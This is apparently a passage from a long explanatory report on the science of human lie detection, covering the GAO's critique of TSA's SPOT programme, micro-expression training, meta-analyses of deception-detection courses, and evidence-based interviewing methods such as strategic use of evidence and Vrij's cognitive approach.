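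The reasons for the arrests also suggest that the two groups were treated differently. Every randomly selected passenger whom police arrested had fraudulent documents or a serious prohibited or illegal item. Most arrests in the SPOT group were for other reasons, such as outstanding warrants, public drunkenness or disorderly conduct. An officer who runs a background check may find a warrant that a bag search would not reveal.

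Officers also knew how they had selected each passenger, so they may have searched the randomly selected ones less carefully. The contractor had trained them to search everyone the same way but could not make sure they did. This problem affects the results for documents and illegal items as well as arrests.

The random selection was also not truly random. At one airport, officers called out whatever number came to mind, such as "seven", and picked the seventh passenger. Some airports left out types of passengers whom local officials thought it unreasonable to search, and these may have been lower-risk than average. If so, leaving them out would have made random selection look better, so not all of the study's flaws favoured SPOT. The timing also differed, with 61% of the random selections taking place between July and September 2010, compared with 33% of the SPOT selections.

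SPOT may still have found more offenders than random selection would have. But someone who is nervous about drugs in their suitcase may behave quite differently from someone planning an attack. In a 2008 report for the Department of Defense, JASON, a group of scientific advisers, criticised studies that treated catching smugglers or people with outstanding warrants as equivalent to catching terrorists.

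The contractor also examined 41 of the signs, using records of almost 250,000 referrals from 2006 to 2010, and found that 14 were associated with a higher likelihood of at least one high-risk outcome. GAO analysed the full set of records and found 18 such signs. It also found 20 that were associated with a lower likelihood of at least one high-risk outcome, a result missing from the contractor's report.

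Neither analysis shows which signs work. The database accepted only eight behaviours per passenger, so the records were often incomplete. They also covered only people who had already scored enough points for a referral. A passenger who showed one sign needed fewer of the others to reach the threshold, and this alone could make some signs look more or less useful than they were.

### Differences between officers and airports

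GAO interviewed 25 officers at four airports, and 21 said that officers could differ in how they interpreted some of the behaviours. GAO then compared the referral rates of 2,199 officers over two years. The rates ranged from 0 to 26 referrals per 160 hours of watching passengers. At least 76 officers took part in no referrals.

The airport where an officer worked explained more of the variation in referral rates than anything else GAO examined. TSA suggested that airports differed in their passengers, their airlines and how readily local police responded, but could not supply the data to test this. Such differences could produce uneven referral rates even if all officers applied the signs consistently. The simplest way to check whether they did would have been to have several officers score the same passengers and compare the results. TSA planned such a study for 2014, more than seven years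 after it first deployed the programme.

Prejudice can also affect how officers judge subjective signs. Five of the 25 officers said that colleagues at their airports were selecting passengers by race, national origin or appearance, although GAO did not verify their accounts. TSA investigators concluded that a manager at Newark airport had directed some profiling, and TSA fired him. In Boston, the department's inspector general found no indication that officers had racially profiled passengers to meet quotas but found evidence of "appearance profiling". The SPOT database did not record race, so GAO could not establish how widespread the problem was.

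A small 2010 study of a similar programme in another country found that passengers selected for their behaviour were more likely than randomly selected ones to be sent for further questioning. The difference disappeared when the researchers compared the first group with passengers who had similar physical attributes. They concluded that the original result was due more to profiling than to reading behaviour.

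### The department's reply

In 2013 GAO recommended that the department limit funding for behaviour detection until TSA had valid evidence that it worked. The department refused, arguing that airport security relied on several layers of protection and that weakening one might harm the others. GAO replied that TSA had never measured how much behaviour detection contributed.

The department also objected that the research GAO cited had not taken place in airports. GAO had relied on four reviews covering more than 400 studies, which found that people detect deception at about chance or slightly better. GAO pointed out that some of those studies involved high-stakes lies, including police interviews with a murder suspect. Still, the objection has some merit, because most experiments test whether people can detect lies about the past, whereas TSA wanted to know what passengers were planning to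 do. GAO found little research on detecting hostile intentions from behaviour, which also meant that TSA had little evidence for its method.

The department also argued that GAO had ignored what passengers said. Officers checked whether people's accounts of their trips agreed with their travel documents and belongings. This is a good argument for asking questions, since a ticket can contradict a false story, but it is a weaker defence of SPOT because officers held the longer conversations only after selecting someone for extra screening.

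The department also said that SPOT looked only for people showing emotions such as fear or stress, who could then be screened further, and did not try to identify liars or terrorists. But TSA's strategic plan said that behaviour detection must be dedicated to finding "individuals with the intent to do harm". Even if officers could reliably recognise stress, doing so would be useful only if stressed passengers were more dangerous than calm ones. Many innocent people are nervous in airports because they are late, afraid of flying or worried about being searched.

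### The 2017 review and the end of the programme

In March 2015, Congress withheld $25 million from TSA's headquarters budget until the agency submitted evidence for the signs. TSA shortened its list from 94 signs to 36 and gave GAO 178 sources to support them.

GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) reports that 137 of the 178 sources TSA cited for its 36 signs were news articles, opinion pieces, presentations by police or industry groups, and screenshots of medical websites. Another 21 discussed research without presenting original data. The remaining 20 were original studies, but five did not meet accepted research standards and 12 did not support the signs TSA had cited them for. The three valid sources supported eight signs, which left TSA with no valid evidence for the other 28. The 36 signs included the way a person swallows and how wide their eyes are open.

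GAO did not show that the 28 signs were useless, and a sign can be informative before anyone has studied it. But TSA chose these sources itself, after using behaviour detection for more than ten years and two years after Congress demanded evidence.

In fiscal 2017 TSA ended the standalone programme. It eliminated the job of behaviour detection officer and moved about 2,660 screeners and $196 million into ordinary checkpoint screening, according to GAO. TSA officials said GAO's recommendation was one of several reasons for the earlier cuts in officer numbers. The practice may have continued after the programme ended, since GAO's July 2017 report still described the 36 signs as in use. GAO's account of the changes stops at fiscal 2018, so it does not show how much ordinary screeners rely on behaviour in 2026.

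### What a micro-expression can reveal

Part of the scientific case for this training rests on micro-expressions, facial expressions that last a fraction of a second and show an emotion someone is trying to hide. For example, a frightened smuggler who smiles at an officer might briefly raise his eyebrows and draw them together. Ekman, who popularised the idea, calls micro-expressions "one of the most effective nonverbal behaviors to monitor" for dishonesty, as quoted in Salon's *You can't really tell if someone is lying from their facial expressions* (2022).

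Micro-expressions seem to be rare. For *Reading Between the Lies* (2008), Stephen Porter and Leanne ten Brinke showed people emotional pictures and asked them to respond with either a genuine or a false expression. They examined 697 expressions frame by frame and found micro-expressions in only 2% of them. About 22% of participants showed at least one. Each one involved only the upper or lower half of the face. People with more to lose might show more, but an officer who depends on micro-expressions will often see none.

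Micro-expressions are also hard to detect in time. A 2013 report by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, said that frame-by-frame analysis of video could reveal a link between micro-expressions and deception. But it concluded that the technique was unsuitable for checkpoints because the analysis takes hours.

Even an officer who notices a micro-expression and correctly identifies the emotion does not know what caused it. A flash of fear could come from a smuggler afraid of being caught or an honest traveller afraid of being disbelieved. People also hide feelings for reasons unrelated to lying, such as grief after a funeral or anger at a rude official. Ekman himself warns against what he calls the Othello error, after Shakespeare's character, who mistakes his wife's distress for proof of her guilt. Some liars also feel no strong emotion that an officer could detect.

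Recognising brief expressions is a different skill from detecting lies. The Army's course improved the first skill, but trained participants did not become significantly better than the controls at judging credibility.

### A test of micro-expression training

In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues (2019) examined whether Ekman's Micro-Expressions Training Tool, which teaches people to recognise micro-expressions, helps them detect lies. They randomly assigned 90 participants to train with the tool, take a bogus course, or receive no training. Each participant then judged whether the person in each of five randomly selected videos was lying or telling the truth.

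People who had learned about micro-expressions did no better than those in the other two groups, and overall accuracy was slightly below chance. Chris Street, one of the researchers, said that most people in the field already doubted the training tool. He was worried that the US government had started using it anyway, according to the University of Huddersfield's *Study finds flaws in leading security lie detection training tool*.

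The experiment was small. If the groups were equal in size, each made 150 judgments, and chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 6 percentage points between any two groups. The result is therefore reasonable evidence against a large benefit, but the experiment could easily have missed a gain of 3 or 4 points. An agency that wants to pick out rare offenders would need a much larger gain.

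No one has shown that the training works when emotions run high. This makes it less convincing when defenders of behaviour reading again object that the stakes were too low, since calm liars may show few micro-expressions. Porter and ten Brinke's participants rarely showed micro-expressions even when reacting to disturbing pictures.

The deception researcher who wrote the Salon article says there is "not a shred of evidence" that micro-expression training works. Supporters could cite the FBI course, which included training in facial expressions and improved officers' scores on the theft videos. But that study had no untrained group, and its results cannot separate the effect of the lessons on faces from that of the rest of the course.

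## What thirty controlled training experiments show together

Most experiments on lie-detection training are too small to measure a modest benefit. A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, so much of the chance variation cancels out. Mark Frank and Thomas Feeley published one in 2003, and Driskell published a larger one in 2012. The most thorough is *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, by Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016). In all three, trained people were more accurate on average than untrained people, but the size of the difference varied.

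| | Frank and Feeley | Driskell | Hauch and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies | 11, all published | 16, all published | 30, of which 8 unpublished |
| Average effect of training (d or g) | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

Frank and Feeley reported their result as a correlation of 0.20, which is equivalent to a d of 0.41. Driskell's analysis covered 2,847 trainees.

Part of the disagreement is about double counting. Many experiments compared several trained groups with the same untrained group. Frank and Feeley treated each of these comparisons as a separate experiment, and so did Driskell in the main analysis. If an untrained group happened to do badly, every comparison with it would exaggerate the benefit of training. Hauch and colleagues averaged the comparisons within each study first, and they think the double counting inflated the earlier estimates. But Driskell also tried averaging within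 studies and got 0.54, slightly above the main analysis's 0.50.

The experiments that Driskell left out probably matter more. Hauch and colleagues found 13 of them, and their average effect was only 0.08, which could easily be due to chance. A simple average of 16 studies at 0.54 and 13 studies at 0.08 is about 0.33, almost exactly Hauch and colleagues' result.

### How much accuracy improves

The 30 experiments took place between 1981 and 2011 and had 3,614 participants. Each compared trained people with untrained people. Of the 29 that described their judges, 25 used students and three used police or parole officers. The judges assessed about 20 statements on average, usually on video.

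Converting the average effect of 0.331 into percentage points requires a figure for how widely people's scores vary. In one of the experiments in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, 117 people had an average accuracy of 55.7%, and a test of whether this was better than 50% gave a t value of 5.82. A t value is the difference divided by its standard error, and the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. So:

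standard deviation = 5.7 × √117 ÷ 5.82 ≈ 10.6 percentage points

gain from training = 0.331 × 10.6 ≈ 3.5 percentage points

Someone who would have scored 54% without training would therefore score between 57% and 58% with it, which is about one more correct verdict in every 29. The standard deviation depends on the length of the test, but the estimated gain is much the same for a test of 20 statements, where chance alone makes scores vary by about 11 points. Frank and Feeley's effect size of 0.41 converts to 4.3 points, close to the 4-point gain in their review.

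The effect of training varied widely around the average. Trained people did worse than untrained people in ten of the 30 experiments. Effect sizes ranged from −0.67, in Kassin and Fong's test of Reid materials, to 1.42. Hauch and colleagues estimated that about 80% of this variation came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. An agency therefore could not assume that its own course would produce the average gain or any gain at all.

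### Suspicion and skill

Only 11 of the 30 studies reported accuracy for lies and truths separately. In those studies, training improved lie accuracy (g = 0.422) but had almost no effect on truth accuracy (g = 0.060).

A course that only makes people more suspicious can also raise their accuracy at spotting lies. With no gain in skill, the average judge could go from catching 47% of lies to catching 54%, but would then accept 54% of truths, down from 61%.

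Worthless training can cause this kind of shift. Hauch and colleagues describe two experiments in which Jaume Masip and colleagues taught some participants supposed signs of lying and others supposed signs of honesty, none of which were informative. Those looking for lies became much more likely to call statements lies, and those looking for honesty became much more likely to call them true. Untrained participants did not change. Similarly, *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* (2025) cites a large replication study in which more trusting people believed more statements but were no more accurate.

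In the 11 studies, however, training seems to have given people a little real skill, which helped them catch more liars but not clear more honest people. If training had only made them more suspicious, truth accuracy should have fallen by about as much as lie accuracy rose, but on average it did not fall. Suspicion also cannot explain much of the gain in overall accuracy when half the statements are lies.

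The practical value of that skill is small. On a test with ten lies and ten truths, chance makes judges' accuracy vary by about 16 points for lies and 15 for truths. On that basis, training would raise accuracy from 47% to about 54% for lies and from 61% to about 62% for truths. The real gains could be somewhat larger, because judges also differ in how trusting they are. Among 1,000 statements, 50 of them lies, a trained judge would catch 27 lies and make 361 false accusations. About 7% of the judge's accusations would be right, compared with 6% before training.

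### Training people to listen to the words

What the course taught made a considerable difference. The last column uses the same standard deviation of 10.6 points.

| What people learned from | Studies | Effect (g) | Approximate gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal content | 7 | 0.65 | 7 points |
| A combination of methods | 9 | 0.34 | 4 points |
| Behaviour, voice or both | 10 | 0.28 | 3 points |
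| Feedback on their verdicts | 4 | 0.19 | 2 points |

Courses on verbal content teach people to examine the account itself. Many of them draw on criteria-based content analysis, a list of 19 features that psychologists expect to find more often in memories of real events than in invented stories. On this view, an account is more likely to be true if it is logically structured and contains many details, such as what people said to each other. Another method, reality monitoring, involves looking for information about sights, sounds, places, times and feelings. It makes sense that these courses would work better, because the amount of detail in a story is a better sign of lying than gaze or fidgeting. Training in vocal cues alone had an average effect of only 0.03.

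But five of the seven studies on verbal content taught people signs of honesty, which no other type of course did, so it is hard to tell whether people benefited from attending to the words or from looking for signs of honesty. In the studies that taught signs of honesty and reported the results separately, truth accuracy rose sharply (g = 0.784). In those that taught signs of lying, it did not rise (g = −0.050). Hauch and colleagues warn that the rise may partly reflect greater trust. Greater trust alone should have lowered lie accuracy, but it rose slightly in the same studies (g = 0.246). That is some evidence of real skill, but it comes from only four experiments.

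Four of the five studies in which participants learned signs of honesty came from the research group of Siegfried Sporer, who helped write the meta-analysis. The results may well be right, but the case for verbal training would be stronger if more of the evidence came from other laboratories.

In *A comparison of the effectiveness of two types of deceit detection training*, Stanley and Webster (2019) randomly assigned about 150 older adults to learn facial cues, learn verbal cues or receive no training. Both trained groups became better at recognising the cues they had studied. But the facial-cue group became worse at detecting lies, while the untrained group improved. As with the Air Force course, people could learn the material without being able to use it to judge strangers.

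### Longer courses and higher stakes

Training that lasted 5 to 20 minutes had no measurable effect (g = −0.03). The effect was 0.39 for training of 21 to 60 minutes and 0.49 for training of one to three hours. Very short courses therefore seem ineffective, but the evidence that three hours is better than one is weak, because only three studies with 201 participants tested the longest courses and more than half of the 30 studies did not report how long the training took. All the reported durations were far shorter than the roughly 88 hours of classes at the FBI's academy.

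Written instructions, with or without a lecture, worked better than a lecture or video alone, which had no benefit (g = −0.07). Hauch and colleagues suggest this is because people could reread the written material at their own pace. Practising on examples made no difference, and neither did having a trainer in the room.

Defenders of training argue that it works better than these experiments suggest. Frank and Feeley object that most studies used trivial lies, unsuitable tests or poor courses. Matsumoto and colleagues say that most of the studies in Frank and Feeley's review trained people for less than an hour or taught signs of lying that research did not support. They also cite a later review by O'Sullivan and colleagues, which covered nine more studies, often with more precise methods, and found much larger gains.

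The results on stakes give this argument limited support. Across all types of training, the benefit did not depend significantly on how much senders wanted to be believed. For courses on behaviour and voice, however, the effect was 0.01 when senders had no special motivation and 0.45 when they had a moderate incentive, as we would expect if liars show more visible signs when they have something to lose. But the only study of these courses with highly motivated senders found that training made people less accurate (g = −0.36). It had just 20 participants, so the question remains open.

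### Unpublished studies

The average effect of training was 0.37 in the 22 published studies and 0.20 in the eight unpublished ones. This suggests that studies in which training worked were more likely to be published. One statistical correction for missing studies reduced the overall effect only slightly, from 0.331 to 0.312.

That correction may be too small. The four studies by Sporer's group that taught signs of honesty were all unpublished, and their average effect was 0.57. The averages and their margins of error imply that the other four unpublished studies had an average effect of roughly zero. These four results make it more likely that published studies overstate the benefits of training, though they are too few to show that training is useless.

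### What bogus training reveals

The design of an experiment also affects how successful the training looks. Hauch and colleagues separately analysed two studies of the Agent99 software that tested people before and after training but had no untrained group. The average improvement, weighted by the number of participants, was 0.69. In six other studies that tested both trained and untrained people before and after, the advantage of training was only 0.18. The courses differed and the figures are not on exactly the same scale, but the gap suggests that people's scores can rise for reasons other than the training.

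Any lesson on lying may make people listen more critically, so comparing trained people with an untrained group does not show whether the content of a course matters. Levine and colleagues tested this in 2005 by giving some participants bogus training in behaviours with no known connection to lying.

In their first experiment, people given bogus training were more accurate than both the untrained group and those given real training. This result did not recur in the second experiment. The researchers then checked their recordings for behaviours that actually differed between the liars and the truth-tellers, and taught those behaviours in a final experiment. Real training now improved accuracy, but people with bogus training also did better than untrained people (g = 0.57).

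The final experiment shows that people can use behavioural cues if someone has already established which ones separate liars from truth-tellers in a given set of recordings. A police officer meeting a new suspect does not have this information. Levine and colleagues concluded that the benefits of training are generally small, vary greatly from one statement to another, and are not much larger than those of bogus training.

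Hauch and colleagues pooled five experiments with bogus training or bogus feedback and found an average effect of 0.15, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.34. The true average effect could therefore be zero, or large enough to explain the whole benefit of ordinary training. Without the final experiment by Levine and colleagues, the average drops to 0.03, so the idea that any lesson, even a bogus one, improves accuracy depends heavily on one result.

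Later experiments that compared real training with bogus training found no benefit from either. In *The Missing Link in Training to Detect Deception*, Ryan, Sherretts and colleagues (2018) taught one group stereotypes about liars, taught another group cues with research support, and gave a third group no training. The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy. The training was brief, and participants judged only eight people, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Jordan and colleagues used the same three-way comparison to test micro-expression training and also found no advantage for the real course.

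### Practice with feedback and the problem of transfer

Another way to train people is to have them judge many statements and tell them after each one whether they were right. In the meta-analysis, this feedback had only a small effect, which fell to 0.06 without one unusually successful study. Feedback would address Ekman's point that people get too little of it in everyday life, but people who learn that a judgment was wrong still don't know what they should have noticed.

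A longer experiment had much more impressive results at first. Blair, Levine and Vasquez (2015), in *Producing deception detection expertise*, showed 19 graduate students six sets of videos over eight weeks. In the first five sets, people said whether they had cheated on an exam. The students judged whether each person was telling the truth and then learned the answer before the next video. Their accuracy rose steadily, from about 69% on the first set to about 89% on the fifth.

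The sixth set showed people saying whether they had committed a mock robbery. The students' accuracy fell to 46%, which is no better than guessing.

Their skill at judging denials of cheating evidently did not help them judge denials of robbery. They may have learned how honest and dishonest people tend to answer questions about that particular exam. This knowledge can help someone who hears the same kind of lie repeatedly and reliably finds out the truth, but police detectives investigate many kinds of crime and often never learn whether a suspect lied. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that feedback in police work is often inaccurate or incomplete, and conclude that expertise may be possible but is unlikely to extend far beyond the situation in which people acquired it.

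The size of the rise and the fall is less certain. The study's abstract mentions no untrained group, and without one it is unclear whether the later cheating videos were easier than the earlier ones. The robbery videos might also have been unusually hard, in which case untrained students would have done badly on them too. The students scored well above the usual 54% on the first set, which suggests that the cheating interviews were easy to judge. A comparison group that watched only the robbery videos would have shown whether eight weeks of practice affected how well students judged them.

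The FBI course is consistent with this, since the officers studied by Matsumoto and colleagues improved only on the theft videos. In the meta-analysis, by contrast, training worked about equally well for lies about attitudes (g = 0.30), personal experiences (0.40) and staged events such as mock crimes (0.30). People can therefore benefit from training with each kind of lie, but because these figures come from different experiments with different participants, they don't show that practising on one kind makes someone better at detecting another.

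### Knowing the right cues

Research since the meta-analysis gives little reason to expect much more from teaching cues. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and colleagues (2026) examined whether people who already know which verbal cues are informative detect lies better. Their 246 participants listed their beliefs about verbal cues and judged short statements about personal experiences. Those with more accurate beliefs were modestly better at recognising truths, but no better at recognising lies. The researchers conclude that training that just increases knowledge of cues will probably bring only limited improvement in lie detection. They did not train anyone, and few participants knew many valid cues, so the study could have missed a benefit among people who know far more.

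Other methods seem to do better. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) cites research in which people reached about 70% accuracy by systematically scoring the content of statements, using a simple rule such as judging an account by its level of detail, or changing how they interviewed. The paper adds that scoring and interviewing take time and that many researchers consider 70% too low for sensitive decisions. If one statement in twenty were a lie and a judge correctly classified 70% of both lies and truths, only about 11% of the judge's accusations would be right.

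Some of these methods require the judge to ask questions instead of only watching. In an experiment reported in *Using Large Language Model Based AI Suspects to Train Strategic Use* (Li, Granhag and colleagues, 2026), people who learned when to reveal evidence and practised on simulated suspects judged human mock suspects more accurately than untrained interviewers.

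## Questioning and evidence instead of watching

In everyday life, people usually discover a lie by learning something that contradicts it, often long after the liar told it. In 2002 Hee Sun Park, Levine and colleagues asked college students to recall a lie they had discovered and explain how they found out. The table groups their answers, which John Buckley and Andrew Fränz reproduce in *Deception Detection* (2016), their student report at the Naval Postgraduate School.

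| How the student discovered the lie | Share of 194 lies |
|---|---|
| Another person's information | 32% |
| A combination of methods | 31% |
| Physical evidence | 18% |
| The liar's confession | 14% |
| The liar's words or manner at the time | 2% |
| A contradiction with something the student knew | 2% |
| Other | 1% |

Asking people how they discovered a lie may favour answers about solid evidence, because without such evidence they could say only that they suspected one. Novotny, Carr, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *How People Really Suspect and Discover Lies*, randomly assigned 158 students to describe either how they had discovered a lie or how they had come to suspect one. Only 1% of those asked about discovery named the liar's behaviour, compared with 43% of those asked about suspicion. Behaviour may therefore prompt people to look for evidence. But some of the suspicions may have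 been wrong, so the experiment does not show that behaviour leads people to suspect the right person.

Memories of old lies may also be unreliable. For *How People [Try to] Detect Lies in Everyday Life* (2021), Sánchez, Masip and Herrero, 25 students filled in a survey every time they thought they had detected a lie over ten weeks. They reported 67 lies and discovered 61% of them without having suspected anything. Of the clues that exposed these unsuspected lies, 83% had nothing to do with the liar's behaviour. When students did suspect a lie, about a third of the methods they used to check it involved behaviour, but they usually found other methods more useful. They detected 43% of the lies within ten minutes, so discovery is not always slow. Nobody checked whether the 67 statements really were lies.

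In one survey, by contrast, students mentioned more behavioural clues than other clues even when describing how they had detected lies in the past (Sánchez and Masip, 2020, *Do people detect deception the way they think they do?*). The 26 students who described a specific lie gave an average of 3.1 behavioural clues and 1.8 others. However, counting clues favours behaviour, because a blush, a pause and an averted gaze count as three clues, while a text message that proves the lie counts as one. The gap is much smaller if we count these students instead, since 81% mentioned at least one behavioural clue and 73% mentioned at least one of another kind.

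Experiments give clearer evidence that information about the context helps. Sánchez and colleagues cite eight experiments by J. Pete Blair and colleagues in which judges who had only the sender's behaviour were right 57% of the time, while those who also had information about the context were right 75% of the time.

In another experiment, by Charles Bond and colleagues, judges who knew only what each sender stood to gain by lying or telling the truth scored 97%. Judges who only watched the senders scored 51%, and those who had both kinds of information scored 76%, so watching the senders made informed judges much less accurate. The 97% was possible because almost all the senders did what their incentives favoured. In other settings, many people who would gain from lying tell the truth, and a judge who relied on motive alone would wrongly accuse them.

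### Questions that make answers more useful

An interviewer who understands the situation can also ask better questions. A diagnostic question is one that liars and truth-tellers are likely to answer differently, or whose answer the interviewer can check. In *Diagnostic Utility* (2014), Levine, Blair and Clare reported six experiments on such questions.

In the sixth experiment, judges watched recordings of students who denied cheating in a trivia game like the one described earlier. Half of these students had cheated. The interviewer used one of three sets of questions, and the judges' accuracy depended heavily on the set. The last row of the table shows the results when Buckley and Fränz played the same recordings to military officers.

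| Judges | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 29% | 64% | 72% |
| Students | 39% | 67% | 73% |
| International military officers | 36% | 55% | 70% |

In the first set, the interviewer asked, "Why should I believe you?" This question is nearly useless, because honest players and cheats can both answer that they are honest and would never cheat.

In the third set, the interviewer asked players to "explain how you knew the right answer" to the questions they got right. A player who knew the name of a river might have learned it at school or on holiday, but a cheat who copied it has to invent an explanation. The interviewer also asked what the player's partner would say about cheating. An honest player can answer this easily, while a cheat has to guess whether the partner will keep quiet. The interviewer can then check the answer with the partner.

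The experts did worse than guessing on the first set. If they had reversed all their verdicts, they would have scored 71%, so something in those interviews separated honest players from cheats, but the experts misread it. The questions may have caused this, since an honest person who has to justify being believed may sound uneasy or offended.

The players themselves may also have caused the low accuracy. Judges saw only four interviews for each set, each with a different player, two of them honest and two of them cheats. Two awkward honest players and two charming cheats could push accuracy far below 50% whatever the interviewer asked. The researchers matched honest players with cheats of the same sex and race and similar appearance, but this would not remove differences in manner.

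The other experiments make it less likely that the players alone explain the results. In the first three, diagnostic questions produced accuracy above 70% with both students and experienced judges. In the fourth and fifth, Levine and colleagues found that questions could also make judgments less accurate.

### Military officers and the same recordings

The officers in Buckley and Fränz's study came from 23 countries, and most or all of them spoke English as a second language. Each officer watched all 12 interviews, which were about two minutes long. The published averages give equal weight to two groups, the 15 officers who had regularly interviewed or interrogated people in their job and the other 37. Weighting each officer equally instead gives 36%, 54% and 68%, so the pattern is the same.

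Officers with formal training in interviewing or interrogation did no better than the others. The 13 trained officers scored 31%, 44% and 65% on the three sets, compared with 38%, 57% and 69% for the other 39. Officers with experience scored 73% on the third set, against 66% for the rest. Both differences could be due to chance. The study could have missed a modest benefit of training, since it included so few trained officers and only four interviews for each set.

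An earlier thesis at the same school, *Deception detection process and accuracy*, reported similar scores of 71% for experts and 64% for non-experts. These replications are good evidence that the result holds for new judges, but much weaker evidence that the questions would work on new players, because Buckley and Fränz used the original recordings. A better test would assign each set of questions at random to a large number of players.

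### Interviews that end in a confession

Levine and colleagues also let experts conduct the interviews themselves. *Decades of lie detection research has been unrealistic* (Jarrett, 2014) describes two of these experiments. In the first, 33 students played a quiz for cash prizes, and four cheated. An expert interrogator then spent about four minutes with each student, asking how they had known the answers, how someone might have cheated and what their partner would say. All four cheats confessed and nobody else did, so the expert identified every cheat. Another 136 students watched the tapes and were 92.7% accurate.

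In the second experiment, five US federal agents held 89 interviews. Cheating had occurred in 40 cases, and the agents obtained confessions in 34 of them. Again, no innocent student confessed. The agents' accuracy at judging whether cheating had occurred ranged from 94.7% to 100%. Another 34 students who watched the recordings were 93.6% accurate.

These scores are not comparable with the usual 54%, because nobody has to detect a lie once the liar has confessed. An observer in the second experiment who believed every confession and every denial would have been right about 34 cases of cheating and 49 cases without cheating, or 93.3% of the total. The students who watched the recordings did almost exactly as well, so their score does not show that they could recognise a false denial. In the first experiment, someone who called all 33 players honest would have scored 88%.

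Confessions and base rates can greatly affect measured accuracy. In another cheating experiment, 157 viewers watched interviews with 104 players and were right 72% of the time. Their accuracy fell to 62% after the researchers excluded confessions and adjusted for the share of players who had cheated.

Getting a true confession is still a valuable skill, and may matter more to police than judging denials. But the expert in the first experiment was trained in the Reid technique and used its tactic of offering a less shameful explanation. He threatened an investigation if a student had cheated to sabotage the study, and suggested that cheating for money would not be so bad.

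No student confessed in the 78 interviews where there had been no cheating. With so few interviews, the true rate of false confessions could still be as high as about 4%. The interviews also lasted at most 18 minutes, far less than those that led to most known false confessions.

### Holding evidence back

An interviewer who already has evidence can learn a lot by choosing when to reveal it. Pär Anders Granhag and Maria Hartwig developed a method for doing this, called the strategic use of evidence. It relies on guilty people's tendency to avoid details that an investigator could disprove. Innocent people usually have less reason to leave those details out.

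Suppose somebody stole a laptop from an office on Tuesday evening. The door log shows that an employee called Daniel used his card to enter at 6.12 p.m. An investigator might proceed as follows.

1. Before the interview, she lists innocent explanations for the log. Daniel may have gone back for something he had forgotten, or lent his card to a colleague.
2. She asks him to describe his evening and does not mention the log. He says he left work at half past five and went home.
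3. She asks about the innocent explanations, still without mentioning the log. Daniel says that he did not return to the building and that nobody else uses his card.
4. She tells him about the log and asks him to explain it.

Daniel now has to change his story or dispute the log. If he had innocently gone back for his umbrella, he would probably have said so when the investigator asked whether he had returned. If she had shown him the log at the start, a guilty Daniel could have made up the umbrella story, and his account would have sounded just like an innocent man's.

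The contradiction does not prove that Daniel stole the laptop. He may have forgotten a brief visit or been hiding something else, such as an affair with a colleague, or the door log's clock may have been wrong. The investigator still has to check these possibilities, but she has learned more than she would have by watching his face, without accusing him or lying about the evidence.

In 2006 Hartwig, Granhag and colleagues tested training in the method with interviewers who questioned mock suspects themselves. *Translating theory into practice*, by Vrij, Leal and colleagues, cites an accuracy of 57% from this experiment, close to the average for police and other professionals. Social Science Space's *Putting the Detective Work in Lie Detection* (2015) reports that accuracy rose to what Levine calls "an impressive 85 percent" when interviewers withheld evidence to see whether suspects would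 contradict it. If the 85% comes from the same experiment, as seems likely, the method improved accuracy by 28 percentage points, about eight times the average gain in the 30 controlled training experiments.

Such experiments test the method in good conditions because the researchers can supply true, relevant evidence. A detective may have a mistaken witness or no evidence.

If one statement in twenty were a lie, only about 23% of accusations would be right, even with 85% accuracy for both lies and truths. Lies are likely to be more common among people whom police already have some reason to suspect.

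### Making lies harder to tell

Aldert Vrij's cognitive approach assumes that lying usually takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to invent a plausible story and remember it. If the interviewer makes answering harder, liars should struggle more than truth-tellers, and the difference should show in what they say. Interviewers can use this approach without having evidence.

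An interviewer can make the interview more demanding by asking for the story in reverse order or giving the person a second task to do while talking. The interviewer can also encourage people to say more, for example by playing them a model statement, which is a very detailed account of something unrelated. Truth-tellers can then add details from memory, but liars may run out of ideas or fear saying something that can be disproved.

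Interviewers can also ask questions that liars do not expect. Someone who has prepared a false reason for a trip may have no answer ready when asked how they planned it. Asking them to draw a place, or to say where people were in relation to one another, can have the same effect. A liar can answer "I can't remember", but that sounds suspicious if the question is about an important part of the story.

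Vrij and colleagues taught the approach to 27 experienced British detectives in a one-day workshop. Each detective interviewed one mock suspect in the morning and another after the training. One suspect lied and the other told the truth, but the detectives did not know this. In one of the two scenarios, truth-tellers had spent about 15 minutes in a restaurant, while liars had been there but had not stayed.

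The detectives' accuracy rose from 59% (16 correct verdicts) before the training to 74% (20) afterwards. They identified two of 13 liars before the training and seven of 14 afterwards, and they believed every truth-teller both times. Vrij and colleagues argue that greater suspicion cannot explain the gain, because it would also have made the detectives doubt truth-tellers.

This argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because only 13 detectives interviewed a truth-teller after the training. Even if they had become suspicious enough to disbelieve one truth-teller in ten, there would be about a one-in-four chance that none of the 13 made a false accusation. The detectives also rated each suspect's truthfulness from 0% to 100%, and these ratings are evidence of a real improvement. After the training, their average rating fell from 75% to 64% for liars and rose slightly, from 80% to 85%, for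 truth-tellers.

Vrij and colleagues think practice is unlikely to have helped the detectives, who interview suspects regularly. But the workshop had no control group, and a day of learning about lies may simply have made the detectives listen more carefully.

### Techniques that detectives thought they had used

Of the 27 detectives, 26 believed that after the training they had used at least one of four techniques: model statements, reverse order, drawings, and questions about where people or objects were. When the researchers checked the transcripts, they found that only 18 had asked any question based on these techniques as taught.

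Vrij and colleagues also report that the detectives believed they had used an average of 2.59 of the four techniques but had actually used 0.96. The second figure is doubtful because the paper gives its standard deviation as 0.19, and if nine detectives used none of the techniques, it would have to be at least 0.69. The comparison between 26 and 18 detectives is therefore more reliable, and it still shows that asking interviewers what they did is a poor way to judge whether training has worked.

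Detectives who based a larger share of their questions on the techniques were more accurate (a correlation of 0.44). This may be because the techniques worked, or because the better interviewers learned them faster.

The approach predicts that truth-tellers will give more detail than liars, especially after the training, but the study found no significant difference. The researchers blame the detectives' questions. In the restaurant scenario, 54% of the questions concerned what happened before the suspect entered the restaurant, when liars and truth-tellers had done the same things. Only 11% concerned what happened inside. Several detectives asked for a description of the room, but even if liars didn't expect this question, it was not much use because they had seen the room and could answer truthfully.

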